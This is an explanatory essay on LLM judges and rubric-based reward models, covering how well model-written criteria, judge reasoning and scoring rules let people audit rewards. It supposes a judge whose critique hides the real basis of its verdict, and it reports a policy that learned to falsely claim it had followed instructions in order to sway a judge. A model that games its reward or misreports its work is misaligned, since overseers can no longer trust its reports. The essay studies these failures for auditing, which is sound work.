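Defenders have some evidence that a judge's reasoning affects its verdict. Chen and colleagues trained the same 32-billion-parameter model to answer without reasoning, using the full training data, and it averaged 77.4% accuracy, against 81.2% for the version that reasons. In a separate experiment, a judge's accuracy rose as they allowed it to reason for longer. These results would be hard to explain if the reasoning had no influence on the verdicts. However, the first comparison also changed the training method, and neither result shows that the considerations written in the reasoning are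 the ones that affected the verdict.

### Paying for better reasons

Several developers have responded by rewarding the critique as well as the verdict. Wang and colleagues give extra reward when a critique makes the same main points as a human one. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, use a second model that learns from human critiques which key points a good critique should cover, and then labels each point as matched, missing or incorrect. A judgment with the wrong verdict earns 0, or −1 if its format is invalid, and one with the correct verdict earns:

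1 + λ × 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

Here m, u and e are the numbers of matched, missing and incorrect points, and λ sets how much the critique counts. A critique that matches three points, omits one and gets one wrong scores 6/9, or about 0.67, on the fraction. The French Revolution critique would lose credit for not mentioning the errors.

*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses no human labels. It rewards verdicts that agree with the judge's own current and past verdicts, and adds 0.1 for the critiques most similar to the others the judge wrote about the same pair. The bonus rewards consistency, so a judge that made the same mistake in every critique would receive it.

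The methods that use human critiques should make the judge's stated reasons sounder, but those reasons can still be unfaithful. A judge could choose a response by its length, then write the critique a careful person would have written, and still receive full reward under EnGRICH.

### What partly faithful reasoning can still expose

Even if the reasoning doesn't show why the response got its reward, a defender can still argue that it contains statements about the response that a person can check, whether or not they caused the verdict. If the judge overlooks the mention of a pharmacist in the ibuprofen answer, it may write that the answer mentions only the leaflet. An auditor who checks this remark will find that it is false and know that the "no" needs another look.

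The sickle-cell judgment shows how useful a judge's reasoning can be for auditing. Chen and colleagues credit RM-R1 with correctly identifying inaccuracies in the first list, and one of the items it called untypical of the disease was "vision loss". But sickle-cell disease can damage the retina and cause vision loss, so that objection is at best debatable. The verdict may still be right, since the judge had other objections. A doctor could spot the weak objection in seconds by reading the critique, but not from a bare preference for the second list.

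An auditor learns more from a false statement in the judge's reasoning than from a true one. An accurate remark about the leaflet provides at least one good reason for the verdict, but it doesn't show whether the judge was reacting to something else, such as length. Partly faithful reasoning is therefore more useful for checking whether a reward was right than for finding out why the judge gave it.

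The judge's reasoning can also help with correcting the rubric. The remark about the leaflet shows the rubric's author a reading they may not have considered, and they can then decide whether leaflets should count, even if the judge's verdict had another cause. Mehta and colleagues' alliteration criterion improved similarly. The writers would have learned from a bare "fail" only that they and the judge disagreed about the poem. Because the judge objected to "his heart" in particular, they could see which word in the criterion needed defining.

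## Criteria the model writes for each query, and the view that both parts are needed

People wrote the alliteration rule, and the judge only applied it. In many newer systems, a model writes criteria for each query, and then the same model or another one grades the responses against them. These generated rubrics read like rules, but nobody approves them before the grading begins, and they come from a model's reasoning about one query, much as a judge's critique does. They therefore fall between the two views described so far.

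### DeepSeek's self-principled critique tuning

In 2025 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek introduced a training method called self-principled critique tuning. It produces a generative reward model that writes its own principles, DeepSeek's word for criteria, before it judges. Given the ibuprofen question and several answers, such a model would go through these steps:

1. It reads the question and the answers together.
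2. It writes principles that suit the question, such as medical accuracy or attention to the user's other medicine.
3. It writes a critique that applies those principles to the answers.
4. It gives each answer its own score, which developers can use directly as a reward.

Reinforcement learning then strengthens the judgments whose scores rank the answers correctly. As with RM-R1, a poor set of principles earns full reward if the ranking is correct.

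To raise accuracy, DeepSeek samples several judgments of the same answers and combines their scores, using a second, "meta" reward model to guide the vote. Because each judgment has its own principles, the final score may rest on several small rubrics with different emphases, and reading one of them would show an auditor only part of the standard.

In many later systems, one model writes the rubric and a separate judge model receives it as input. An auditor can then edit the rubric or give it to a different judge and see what changes. How much the auditor can learn from the rubric still depends on what information the first model had when writing it.

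### What the rubric's author had seen

ReVeR's rubric writer is given only the query. It first reasons about what the user wants, which requirements are explicit and how binding they are, what a competent reader would expect, and how a response could fail while looking relevant. It then writes hard rules, which are mandatory and scored 0 or 1, and principles, which describe qualities that come in degrees and are scored from 0 to 100. Its instructions are to keep a criterion only if it follows from the task, quite different good responses could meet it, and it would stay useful for unseen responses. Every response to the query is then scored with the same rubric.

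Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, start from pairs of responses for which they already know people's preference. Their method builds each training rubric in three steps:

1. A model picks the relevant aspects of quality, such as logic or safety, and analyses each response, quoting the parts of the instruction and the response it relies on.
2. A larger model reads both analyses and writes a short rubric that best explains the gap between the preferred response and the rejected one.
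3. A model judges the pair again using this rubric. If its verdict differs from the known preference, the developers discard the rubric.

They built rubrics this way for 3,000 pairs and used them to train a smaller model to write rubrics. The best version averaged 88.3% accuracy on three benchmarks, against 83.5% for the 32-billion-parameter RM-R1. A judge with no extra training reached 87.6% using the generated rubrics, so most of the benefit did not depend on training the judge.

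| What the author had seen | Example | What the criteria can be |
|---|---|---|
| The query | ReVeR | A commitment made before grading |
| The query and the responses | DeepSeek's method, RM-R1 | A standard chosen with the candidates in view |
| The query, the responses and people's preference | CDRRM's training rubrics | An explanation fitted to a known answer |

Suppose people preferred a short, reassuring answer about ibuprofen over a longer one with a blood-pressure warning. A rubric writer who knows this can write the criteria "reassures the user" and "is brief". A judge using those criteria will pick the short answer, so the rubric passes CDRRM's check. The check removes rubrics that fail to reproduce the preference, but it doesn't test whether the criteria are good reasons for that preference. A rubric writer who has seen only the question might write "warns that ibuprofen can raise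 blood pressure", which would favour the answer people rejected.

To build ReVeR's training data, Liu and Wang had a large model write a rubric from each query and then grade the two responses in separate sessions, without telling it which one people preferred. They then compared the scores with the human preference and discarded pairs where the two disagreed, keeping 30,310 of 41,388. In about 8,200 of the discarded pairs, the response people rejected had scored higher. An auditor could read a sample of those and decide whether the criterion or the preference was at fault.

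This filtering lets people's preferences affect ReVeR's training, since the small rubric writer learns only from rubrics that agreed with those preferences. But the preferences select among finished rubrics without changing them. For each new query, the trained writer sets its criteria before anyone grades a response.

An author who compares responses can also miss what they have in common. If all sixteen sampled answers omit the blood-pressure warning, the author won't see the need for a criterion about it by comparing them. With a query-only rubric, all sixteen would lose the point. The shared deduction would not affect that round of GRPO training, but it would appear in the record, and a later answer that included the warning would earn more.

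Still, it helps to look at responses first, as Surge AI's writers do, because responses reveal misreadings of the query that few people would predict. Knowing which response won is riskier than seeing the responses, because it gives the author a conclusion to defend.

### The case for needing both parts

The strongest argument for keeping both the rubric and the judge's reasoning is that a person needs both to work out how to fix a wrong reward. As in the leaflet dispute, the repair depends on whether the criterion was wrong or the judge misapplied it. The rubric alone doesn't show how the judge applied it. In a free-form critique, the judge applies an unstated standard, which it could have chosen to suit its verdict. To locate the fault, a person needs to see each criterion with the judge's verdict on it and the reasons for that verdict.

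Liu and Wang use an example to compare ReVeR with Rubric-ARM, an earlier system from *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). A user asks for a college recommendation and wants the letter p to appear at least 15 times. Response A contains 16 and response B contains 13. Both systems wrote nearly the same hard rule, but they preferred opposite responses.

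ReVeR's judge counted the letters with a one-line program and chose A in all six runs. Rubric-ARM's judge read the responses and chose B every time. With A shown first, it claimed that only B met the requirement. With B shown first, it claimed that both failed and that B came closer. The two rubrics alone could not explain the disagreement, but someone who also had the verdicts could count the letters, see that Rubric-ARM's judge was wrong, and leave the rule unchanged.

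ReVeR's record also shows a smaller choice. The user asked for "the letter p", but the rule specifies the lowercase letter, so the program ignored capitals. A reader who thinks capitals should count can see from the rule why the program left them out.

This works because the record from ReVeR's judge contains its programs and their output as well as its own prose. The judge may cite only output that a program really returned, and a hard rule without enough evidence scores 0. Ordinary arithmetic then combines the scores:

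reward = hard rules met + (sum of principle scores) / (101 × number of principles)

A response that meets two hard rules and scores 70 and 80 on two principles gets 2 + 150/202, or about 2.74. A response that meets three hard rules and scores 0 on both principles gets 3. The principle scores always add less than 1, so good style cannot make up for a broken rule, and a person can check the total by hand.

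The basic version of ReVeR, with 4 billion parameters, averaged 68.1% accuracy on eleven sets of response pairs, compared with 66.3% for Rubric-ARM, which uses models twice the size, and 65.6% for the best 32-billion-parameter RM-R1. ReVeR's advantage was largest on pairs built from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as word limits. It scored 81.4% on those pairs, compared with 70.8% for Rubric-ARM. On ordinary chat pairs from RewardBench, it scored 81.0%, below RM-R1's 95.3%.

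The programs account for only part of the gain. An untrained copy of the same small model, using the same procedure and access to Python, scored 70.7% on the IFEval pairs. Training on the larger model's rubrics and judgments added the remaining 10.7 points.

Liu and Wang also used the rewards to train a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO. Under Rubric-ARM's reward, the policy's score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, rose from 52.9 to 62.0, but its average on IFEval fell from 77.0 to 73.8. After training, the policy explicitly claimed to have followed the instructions in 56 of its 541 IFEval responses, compared with 1 for the untrained policy and at most 2 for the policies trained with ReVeR. Such claims may mislead a judge that only reads the response, but not a program that counts its words.

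Xu and colleagues had trained the same starting model with Rubric-ARM's reward and found no such decline. Its score on the strictest IFEval measure rose from 72.5% to 76.2%, so the weakness may depend on details of the training. Liu and Wang also worked on Rubric-ARM, so a careless comparison is less likely.

Programs can settle only some criteria. ReVeR's larger model called a program in 58.9% of its judgments, and no program can decide whether a warning is clear enough for a worried patient. For criteria like that, the evidence is the judge's explanation, and the auditor again has to ask whether it is faithful. No judge can fix a bad rubric, either. A model may write one and apply it perfectly, and the reward will be wrong even though the record is neat.

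### How good the generated criteria are

*RubricBench* (2026) measures how often this happens, using 1,147 pairs of responses with a known human preference. The pairs were chosen because they mislead a hasty judge. In some, for example, the worse response is at least 1.5 times as long or sounds more confident. Two annotators independently wrote yes/no criteria for each query without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged their lists, keeping only the criteria both annotators agreed on.

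Each judge then faced the pairs under three conditions. It gave a verdict directly, wrote its own rubric first, or used the human rubric.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
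| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Without a rubric, two judges scored below the 50% expected from guessing because the developers had picked pairs whose weaker response looks better. Writing a rubric helped every judge, though most gained only a few points. Replacing that rubric with the human one while keeping the same judge added 22 to 28 points, so the difference comes from the criteria.

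More computation did not close the gap between model-written and human criteria. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8% when it used 32 generated rubrics instead of 4. Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with only two of the human criteria for each query, well above its best result with criteria it wrote itself.

The developers also ran five methods that prompt a model to write a rubric and measured what share of the human criteria each one recovered. The best recovered 53.8% and the worst 26.3%. The best method starts from general criteria that people wrote, which may explain its lead. Depending on the method, 54.1% to 76.2% of the generated criteria matched nothing in the human rubric. One method wrote about 13 criteria per query, of which roughly 10 had no human counterpart.

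*RubricBench* calls the unmatched criteria hallucinations, which seems too harsh. The human rubrics contain only essential requirements, so a sensible extra criterion would count as a hallucination too. The missing criteria are harder to excuse. One user asks, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without giving an interest rate. The human rubric requires the response to notice the gap, avoid guessing and ask for the rate. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic instead, so the judge accepted a response that assumed 3% and rejected the one that asked.

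Here the judge followed its rubric, and reading its reasoning would only confirm this. The rubric is at fault because it omits a criterion, though nothing in it is false. A missing criterion is much harder for an auditor to spot than a bad one.

Another case has the opposite fault, a sound rubric that the judge did not enforce. A user needed a function for spacing out planets, and the human rubric required a complete replacement that the user could paste in. The judge wrote that response B failed this requirement, but chose B anyway for its better diagnosis of the problem. The error is visible only in the judge's text. Even with human rubrics, no judge in the table scored much above 85%, and *RubricBench* attributes the remaining errors partly to judges that identify the right criterion but fail to enforce it.

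These pairs are unusually hard, so the gap on everyday queries may be smaller. But generated rubrics can also make results worse on easier pairs. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-120B on twelve sets of pairs from three general benchmarks. The model averaged 87.0% without a rubric and 78.5% with rubrics it wrote itself.

### Learning criteria from people's choices

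Sun and colleagues argue that models write poor rubrics because they describe good responses in general, while the judge needs criteria that separate two close candidates. Criteria such as clarity and completeness apply to almost any answer and often favour neither candidate.

The SVR system keeps one bank of criteria for all queries. A model reads pairs with known preferences and proposes criteria that distinguish the winner from the loser. The system then looks for pairs it still ranks wrongly or gets right only narrowly, and has a model write more plausible but inferior answers to the same queries. It derives new criteria from these hard cases and drops criteria that contribute little. After three rounds, the bank held about 1,000 criteria, with 86 in active use.

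To compare responses a and b, the system adds up the evidence from each criterion:

F = α₁w₁z₁ + α₂w₂z₂ + … + α_Mw_Mz_M

M is the number of criteria in the bank, and response a wins if F is positive. A small network reads the query and sets α for each criterion, which is the criterion's relevance to that query and is zero for most criteria. The weight w is the criterion's general importance. The judge decides whether each response passes the criterion and which response does better on it, and these decisions determine z, a number between −1.25 and 1.25.

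In the ibuprofen case, suppose that α × w is 1.2 for the blood-pressure warning and 0.5 for brevity. If only answer a gives the warning and the judge also prefers a on that criterion, z is 1.25 and the criterion contributes 1.5. If both answers pass on brevity but b does slightly better, brevity contributes 0.5 × −0.25, or −0.125. F is then 1.375, and a reader can see that the warning decided the comparison.

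For each new query, SVR uses only the six criteria with the largest values of α × w, and picks them before it sees any response. So although its criteria began as explanations of known preferences, they act as a commitment on new queries. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, SVR reached 82.8% accuracy on RubricBench, compared with 59.0% for the judge's own rubrics and 83.1% for the human ones in the same experiment. Four other models using the same bank reached between 77.4% and 82.4%.

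SVR was almost as accurate as the human rubrics, but it applied a different standard. The two disagreed on 26.8% of the pairs, with SVR alone right on 152 and the human rubrics alone right on 155. One user asked a model to polish a graduate-school self-introduction in Chinese. One response gave four bullet points of advice, and the other returned the full revised text. SVR's criteria concerned bullet structure and coherence, and they favoured the advice. The human rubric required a revised self-introduction, so it favoured the full text.

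SVR's judgments also depend heavily on the weights. When Sun and colleagues kept the same six criteria but weighted them equally, accuracy fell from 82.8% to 64.3%. An auditor who saw the criteria without the weights would understand few of the system's close decisions. The training pairs came from HelpSteer3, a public collection of human preferences that RubricBench also draws on. Sun and colleagues removed overlapping text, but the bank may still reflect preferences that the two collections share. They did not train a policy on the bank's scores.

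Rubric-ARM also learns from preferences, but through reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues start with two 8-billion-parameter models, a rubric writer and a judge, that have learned to imitate example rubrics and judgments. Training then alternates between them:

1. With the writer fixed, the judge earns a reward for choosing the response people preferred. It earns more for following a format in which it addresses every criterion, justifies its overall view and then decides.
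2. With the judge fixed, the writer earns 1 if the judge, using its rubric, chooses the preferred response, and 0 otherwise.

The writer sees only the query and learns people's preferences through this reward. Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8% on standard benchmarks, compared with 70.1% for an earlier system of the same size trained only by imitation. Removing the format reward lowered the average to 72.6%, which suggests that making the judge go through the criteria one by one improves its decisions and produces a better record.

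These gains did not extend to RubricBench's harder pairs, where Sun and colleagues measured Rubric-ARM at 48.6%. GPT-OSS-120B reached 52.0% when given Rubric-ARM's rubrics, but it scored higher with its own.

### Whether training for accuracy keeps the criteria meaningful

For the second version of ReVeR, Liu and Wang took the rubric writer that had learned by imitation and trained it further with reinforcement learning. The reward was 1 when the fixed judge, using the writer's rubric, scored the preferred response higher, and 0 otherwise. They then compared both versions' criteria with the human criteria in RubricBench, using an F1 score that combines the share of human criteria a rubric recovers with the share of its own criteria that match a human one.

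| | Imitation only | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human criteria, chat (F1) | 32.1 | 27.0 |
| Agreement with human criteria, instruction following (F1) | 46.3 | 38.1 |
| Accuracy, chat | 52.7% | 52.3% |
| Accuracy, instruction following | 61.0% | 62.1% |

The rubrics became less like what experts would write, but accuracy barely changed. On instruction-following queries, hard rules fell from 66.1% of the criteria to 52.5%. Principles about general qualities such as accuracy replaced explicit requirements such as writing entirely in Spanish.

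The reward explains the change. If the user asks for Spanish and both responses are in Spanish, a hard rule about Spanish gives each of them 1 point, and the model writing the rubric gets no reward for a tie. A principle scored from 0 to 100 nearly always gives them different scores, and after the extra training the share of tied pairs fell from 4.1% to 1.4%. But if a policy training on this reward began to answer in English, the rubric might contain no criterion that penalised it.

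Policies trained with the two versions did about equally well on Liu and Wang's benchmarks, so losing the criteria did no visible harm there. The revised rubrics still agreed with the human ones more closely than Rubric-ARM's did. Rubric-ARM's F1 scores were 23.6 on chat and 34.9 on instruction following.

The individual criteria remain easy to understand after training for accuracy. In one of Rubric-ARM's published examples, a user asks whether a thumb war is violent, and the first hard rule is that the response must directly address that question. But the list of criteria can become less complete and more general. A general criterion such as "is accurate" leaves the judge to decide what counts as accurate, so an auditor has to rely more on the judge's reasoning as the rubric becomes less informative.

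### What an auditor can check in a generated rubric

If the model wrote the criteria from the query alone, a person can judge whether they fit the query without seeing the responses. A justified verdict on each criterion also lets the person check the grading. For criteria such as word counts, they can rerun the program that checks them, and they can reproduce the total using ReVeR's arithmetic. The criteria, justified verdicts and arithmetic are together enough to explain and challenge most individual rewards.

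If the model saw the responses before writing its criteria, a reader can't tell from the criteria alone whether they guided the verdict or followed from an impression the model had already formed. A reader could test this by having the model write a rubric for the same query with different responses, or with none. Criteria that appear each time probably reflect the task, while those that appear only with a particular response are suspect.

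When a model writes a new rubric for each query, an auditor can learn little from one rubric about the standard applied to the next query. Two users who ask about ibuprofen in slightly different words may get different criteria, and only one of the rubrics may include the blood-pressure warning. An auditor who compares a sample of rubrics for similar queries can learn how often the model omits such a warning, but not which users were affected.

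Correction has the same limit. Adding the missing warning to one generated rubric changes rewards only for that query. To change the rest, the developer must give the rubric-writing model new instructions or retrain it, then check that the new rubrics have not lost anything else, since a model that revises criteria can drift from its original standard. SVR's shared bank is easier to correct because an edited criterion applies to every query that selects it. But the system learned that criterion's weight under the old wording, so the developer would have to refit the weights before trusting the new score.

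## Whether verdicts follow the written criteria

A judge can read a criterion and still decide on some other basis, such as the length of the answer. If this happens often, reading or editing the rubric won't help an auditor much. Experiments from 2026 differ widely on how often it happens, partly because they used very different judges.

### Where the criteria decide almost everything

Asgari and colleagues at Microsoft invented 12 cloud-computing systems and planted two security weaknesses in each. A judge received an inventory of one system and a report on its weaknesses, and decided whether the report was correct. The researchers knew the right decision in every case because they had planted the weaknesses. Of the 72 reports, 24 were correct and 48 had one flaw each, such as a missed weakness or an invented one.

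The judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, graded the reports against two rubrics, and a report had to meet every criterion to pass. For each system, one of the researchers had written six criteria by hand, and Claude Opus 5.5 had written twelve from the inventory alone. The team also varied the format of the criteria. These are the shares of correct reports that passed:

| Format of the criteria | Hand-written | Model-written |
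|---|---|---|
| Yes/no checklist | 95.8% | 4.2% |
| One paragraph, with a single verdict | 97.9% | 4.2% |
| Each criterion scored 1 to 5, with 4 needed to pass | 95.8% | 8.3% |

Both rubrics caught all 48 flawed reports in every format. The model-written rubric failed correct reports mostly because it required things the task did not. One criterion, for example, required a recommendation to disable anonymous access, when the report only had to identify the exposure. Replacing Sonnet with Haiku 5.5 or Opus 5.5 as the judge barely changed the results. The three judges passed 95.8% to 100% of correct reports under the hand-written checklist and 0% to 4.2% under the model-written one.

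The judge also ignored faults that the rubric did not cover. It caught 52.1% of the flawed reports with only two of the hand-written criteria, 74.0% with four, and all of them with all six, while the share of correct reports that passed stayed at 95.8%. When the researchers removed the rubric and asked only whether each report was correct, Sonnet passed every report that had missed a weakness. This is good evidence that the judge was applying the written criteria and had no strict standard of its own.

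Defenders of the rubric also need verdicts to follow the written criteria. If they do, and a correct report fails, the cause is probably a line in the rubric that a person can find and delete.

Asgari and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on RAGTruth, a public collection of model-written answers and summaries in which people have marked every statement the source text does not support. They took 160 responses, half of them faithful to their sources, and had Opus write ten general criteria for faithfulness. The judge passed 80.6% of the faithful responses without a rubric, 77.5% with the three most important criteria, 55.6% with six, and 41.2% with all ten. But the share of unfaithful responses it caught rose from 88.1% to 95.0%.

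One criterion, which prohibited inferences and generalisations beyond what the source directly supports, caused many of the errors. The judge used it to fail 21 or 22 of the 40 faithful answers to questions, depending on the run. Answering a question from several passages usually takes some light inference, which the human annotators had accepted. The judge followed the criterion closely but disagreed with the annotators, so a verdict can follow the written criteria and still be wrong.

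The same kind of rubric had a smaller effect on SummEdits, a collection of summaries that people have labelled as consistent or inconsistent with a conversation. The share of consistent summaries that passed fell from 91.1% without a rubric to 76.7% with ten criteria. General criteria rarely require anything that a consistent summary lacks.

### How the combining rule multiplies small errors

Much of this strictness comes from requiring a response to pass every criterion. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of correct responses on each of ten criteria, and the errors are independent, only about 60% of correct responses (0.95¹⁰) will pass all ten. No single criterion would look faulty to someone reading the rubric or checking a sample of verdicts.

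The aggregator experiment mentioned earlier used another model-written rubric, with about eight criteria for each system, and a larger set of reports. Allowing one failed criterion let most of the correct reports pass, while three rounds of a model reviewing and rewording the criteria left their pass rate at 5.6%. On RAGTruth, the judge passed 75.0% of faithful responses when it read the ten criteria as one paragraph, compared with 41.2% when it used the checklist. Asgari and colleagues explain that the judge, when it read the criteria together, did not fail an otherwise faithful answer over one borderline inference.

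Someone auditing a rejected response therefore has to read the combining rule along with the criteria. An unnecessary criterion does less harm in a weighted sum like the one in the ibuprofen example, where a response that fails it loses only that criterion's share of the points. But training will still favour any responses that happen to meet it.

### Where the same judges disagreed

The three Claude judges disagreed sharply when Asgari and colleagues replaced the specific criteria with a general scale. The judges rated each report from 1 to 5 for groundedness, completeness and how easy it was to act on. When only a 5 counted as a pass, Haiku passed 12.5% of correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%.

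The models were given identical descriptions of the three qualities, so the difference came from how readily each one gives top marks. Changing the pass mark for a single model had just as large an effect. Sonnet passed 95.8% of the reports that missed a weakness when the pass mark was 3, 58.3% when it was 4, and none when it was 5. Someone could not have predicted any of these numbers from the written criterion "completeness: the report covers the security findings".

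The table shows no such disagreement when specific criteria were scored from 1 to 5, so a graded scale alone does not explain it. With the general scale, the judge had to decide both what counted as complete and how close to complete a report had to be to earn a 5.

### A judge that hardly responds to changes

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* describes a judge that hardly seems to apply the rubric. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, graded answers to HealthBench's clinical conversations against criteria that physicians had written for them. The researchers then trained a classifier to predict each yes/no verdict from the text of the criterion alone, without the conversation or the answer. Its balanced accuracy was between 80% and 88%, depending on which model had written the answers, whereas a classifier that ignores its input would score 50%.

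A verdict should depend on the answer, but even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable from the criteria alone, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Most models will tell a patient to see a doctor, but few will name the right starting dose of a second-line drug. A classifier can learn that the first kind of criterion usually gets a "yes" and the second a "no". The researchers acknowledge this explanation and ran two counterfactual tests to account for it.

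In one test, the researchers kept the conversation and the criterion fixed and changed the answer. Another small model, Mistral-7B, wrote one answer meant to meet the criterion and one meant to violate it, and the researchers inspected the pairs by hand. The judge then graded both answers in 493 pairs.

| Answer written to meet the criterion | Answer written to violate it | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge says yes | Judge says no | 186 (37.7%) |
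| Judge says no | Judge says yes | 88 (17.8%) |
| Judge says yes | Judge says yes | 107 (21.7%) |
| Judge says no | Judge says no | 112 (22.7%) |

The judge was right about both answers in only 37.7% of pairs, compared with about 25% expected from tossing a coin for each answer. It gave a "yes" verdict to 59% of the answers written to meet the criterion and 40% of those written to violate it, so its verdicts depended only weakly on the answers. Item difficulty can't explain this, because both answers in a pair were judged against the same criterion. Some of the errors may have come from Mistral-7B, which might have written answers that did not meet or violate the criterion as intended.

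### What reversing a criterion can show

In the other test, the researchers kept the answer fixed and had Mistral-7B reverse the meaning of the criterion. They used 1,000 conversations with answers from Gemma and LLaMA. The verdict changed as it should in 16.8% of cases for Gemma's answers and 32.2% for LLaMA's.

These numbers look even worse than the 37.7%, but they are harder to interpret. The ibuprofen criterion "Tells the user to ask a doctor or pharmacist" can be reversed in at least two ways. If the new criterion is "Does not tell the user to ask a doctor or pharmacist", every answer meets exactly one version, so the verdict has to change. But a model asked for the opposite might instead write "Tells the user there is no need to ask a doctor or pharmacist". An answer that mentions neither doctors nor pharmacists fails both versions, so "no" is the correct verdict on each.

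The results are consistent with many reversals of this second kind. For Gemma's answers, the judge's verdict was "no" on both versions in 82.4% of cases and "yes" on both in 0.8%. For LLaMA's, the figures were 64.7% and 3.1%. The researchers checked by hand that the meaning had been reversed, but a reversal can pass that check and still allow an answer that meets neither version.

Even so, the counts show little sign that the judge followed the written criteria. No answer can meet both a criterion and its reverse, so a judge that follows the criteria should always say "no" to the reversed version after saying "yes" to the original, and should say "no" less often after rejecting the original. Qwen2.5-7B rejected the reversed version at nearly the same rate in both situations, with a difference of less than three percentage points for either set of answers. It seems to have been inclined to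 say "no" regardless of what it was shown.

So the 16.8% should not be read as the share of verdicts that depend on the criterion. The earlier test, which changed the answer, is better evidence that this judge is unreliable. Both tests used a weak judge and inputs written by a weak model.

### What a score of 5 means to a judge

Reversing a rating scale avoids some of these problems because nobody has to rewrite the criterion. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, told judges that 5 meant excellent and 1 very poor, and then gave them the same prompt with the numbers swapped, so that 1 meant excellent. A judge that follows the descriptions should give an excellent response a 5 the first time and a 1 the second. To compare the two, the researchers convert the reversed score back to the usual direction:

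converted score = (lowest score + highest score) − reversed score

On a scale from 1 to 5, a reversed score of 2 becomes 6 − 2 = 4 on the normal scale. The scores agree only if the judge also gave the response a 4 on the normal scale, so a 3 counts as a disagreement even though it is only one point away.

Judges also disagree with themselves when nothing changes. Kim and colleagues therefore ran the normal prompt twice and subtracted one kind of agreement from the other:

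deficit = (agreement between two normal runs) − (agreement between the normal run and the converted reversed run)

For example, on SummEval, a set of rated summaries, Google's open-weight model Gemma-4-31B repeated its normal scores 97.7% of the time. Its normal and reversed scores agreed 80.8% of the time, a deficit of 16.9 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had almost the same agreement after reversal, 81.9%, but it repeated its normal scores only 86.2% of the time. Its deficit was therefore about 4 points, and most of its disagreement would have occurred without the reversal.

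These are the deficits for all seven judges, in percentage points:

| Judge | SummEval | BiGGen-Bench | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 16.9 | 12.3 | 33.3 | 14.0 | 22.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 7.7 | 4.4 | 12.4 | 2.2 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 4.9 | 6.4 | 15.0 | 1.1 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.7 | 5.3 | 12.0 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.9 | 24.2 | 27.2 | 16.1 | 6.7 |
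| GPT-5-mini | 4.2 | 0.8 | 6.7 | 1.7 | 11.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 1.7 |

MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations, uses a scale from 1 to 10. Exact agreement is harder on that scale, so its column is not comparable with the others. Kim and colleagues treat a deficit above 2 points as meaningful, and 30 of the 35 results exceed that. They describe only the four open-weight judges as running at full scale, so the figures for the other three are probably based on fewer responses and less certain.

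The newer OpenAI models do much better than GPT-4o-mini on most of these tests, but size alone does not help. Qwen3.5-122B had a larger deficit than the 27-billion-parameter version on four of the five benchmarks.

Reversal usually did the least harm when the judge could check a response against a source. On SummEval, six of the seven judges had their smallest deficit on consistency, which asks whether a summary's claims match the document. Their deficits were larger on coherence and relevance, which depend more on the judge's impression. The exception was GPT-5.4, which had its largest deficit on consistency. Kim and colleagues offer this pattern only as a hypothesis, because safety was badly affected on BiGGen-Bench even though the safety criteria were fairly explicit.

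Nobody is likely to train a policy on a scale where 1 means excellent, so the direct harm is small. But the results suggest that a judge's scores depend partly on what a 4 or a 5 usually means, so an auditor who reads even careful descriptions of each level may miss something that affects the scores. The test doesn't show whether the judge assessed the response incorrectly or assessed it correctly and wrote the wrong number, but the reward is wrong in either case.

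Averaging the normal and converted scores brought judges closer to human ratings than a single normal run did in 13 of 14 comparisons. Much of this gain may come from grading twice. When Kim and colleagues compared averages of the same number of runs across 20 combinations of judge and benchmark, mixing normal and converted scores never clearly beat both averaging only normal scores and averaging only converted scores.

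### The same rubric under a new judge

Developers who keep a rubric fixed may still replace the judge when a newer version comes out. Zhang and Yang (2026) measured the effect in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*. They used the same prompt to have old and new versions of three open-weight models give an overall score to each of 348 research proposals derived from machine-learning conference submissions.

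A common expectation is that newer judges are stricter, but the three pairs did not behave alike:

- **Qwen 3.5 to 3.6.** The new version was more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations, a moderate shift compared with the ordinary spread of scores.
- **Gemma 3 to 4.** The new version was stricter on a small constructed test set, but only slightly and uncertainly so on a broader sample. It was stricter with weak proposals and more lenient with strong ones.
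- **Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2.** The new version gave 93% of proposals the same score.

Changing the version also changed 37% to 59% of the proposals in Zhang and Yang's top 30%. Some of this turnover occurs even when grading is repeated with the same version, and they attribute 12, 35 and 14 percentage points of the total to the new version for Qwen, Gemma and Mistral respectively.

The new Mistral version still wrote justifications specific to each proposal. When asked to list defects without giving a score, it separated sound proposals from flawed ones by 0.55 standard deviations, whereas the old version's lists had favored the flawed ones by 0.27. The new version failed only at turning this assessment into a score. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored part of the spread in its scores, and it could still tell good work from bad on a set of code reviews. A judge that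 applies a rubric sensibly in one setting may therefore be useless in another.

Proprietary models also changed between versions. GPT-5.5 was 0.73 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the broader sample, and the two versions put 33% of the proposals on different sides of the score threshold. Adjusting the scores with a curve fitted to 48 examples reduced that share to 19%.

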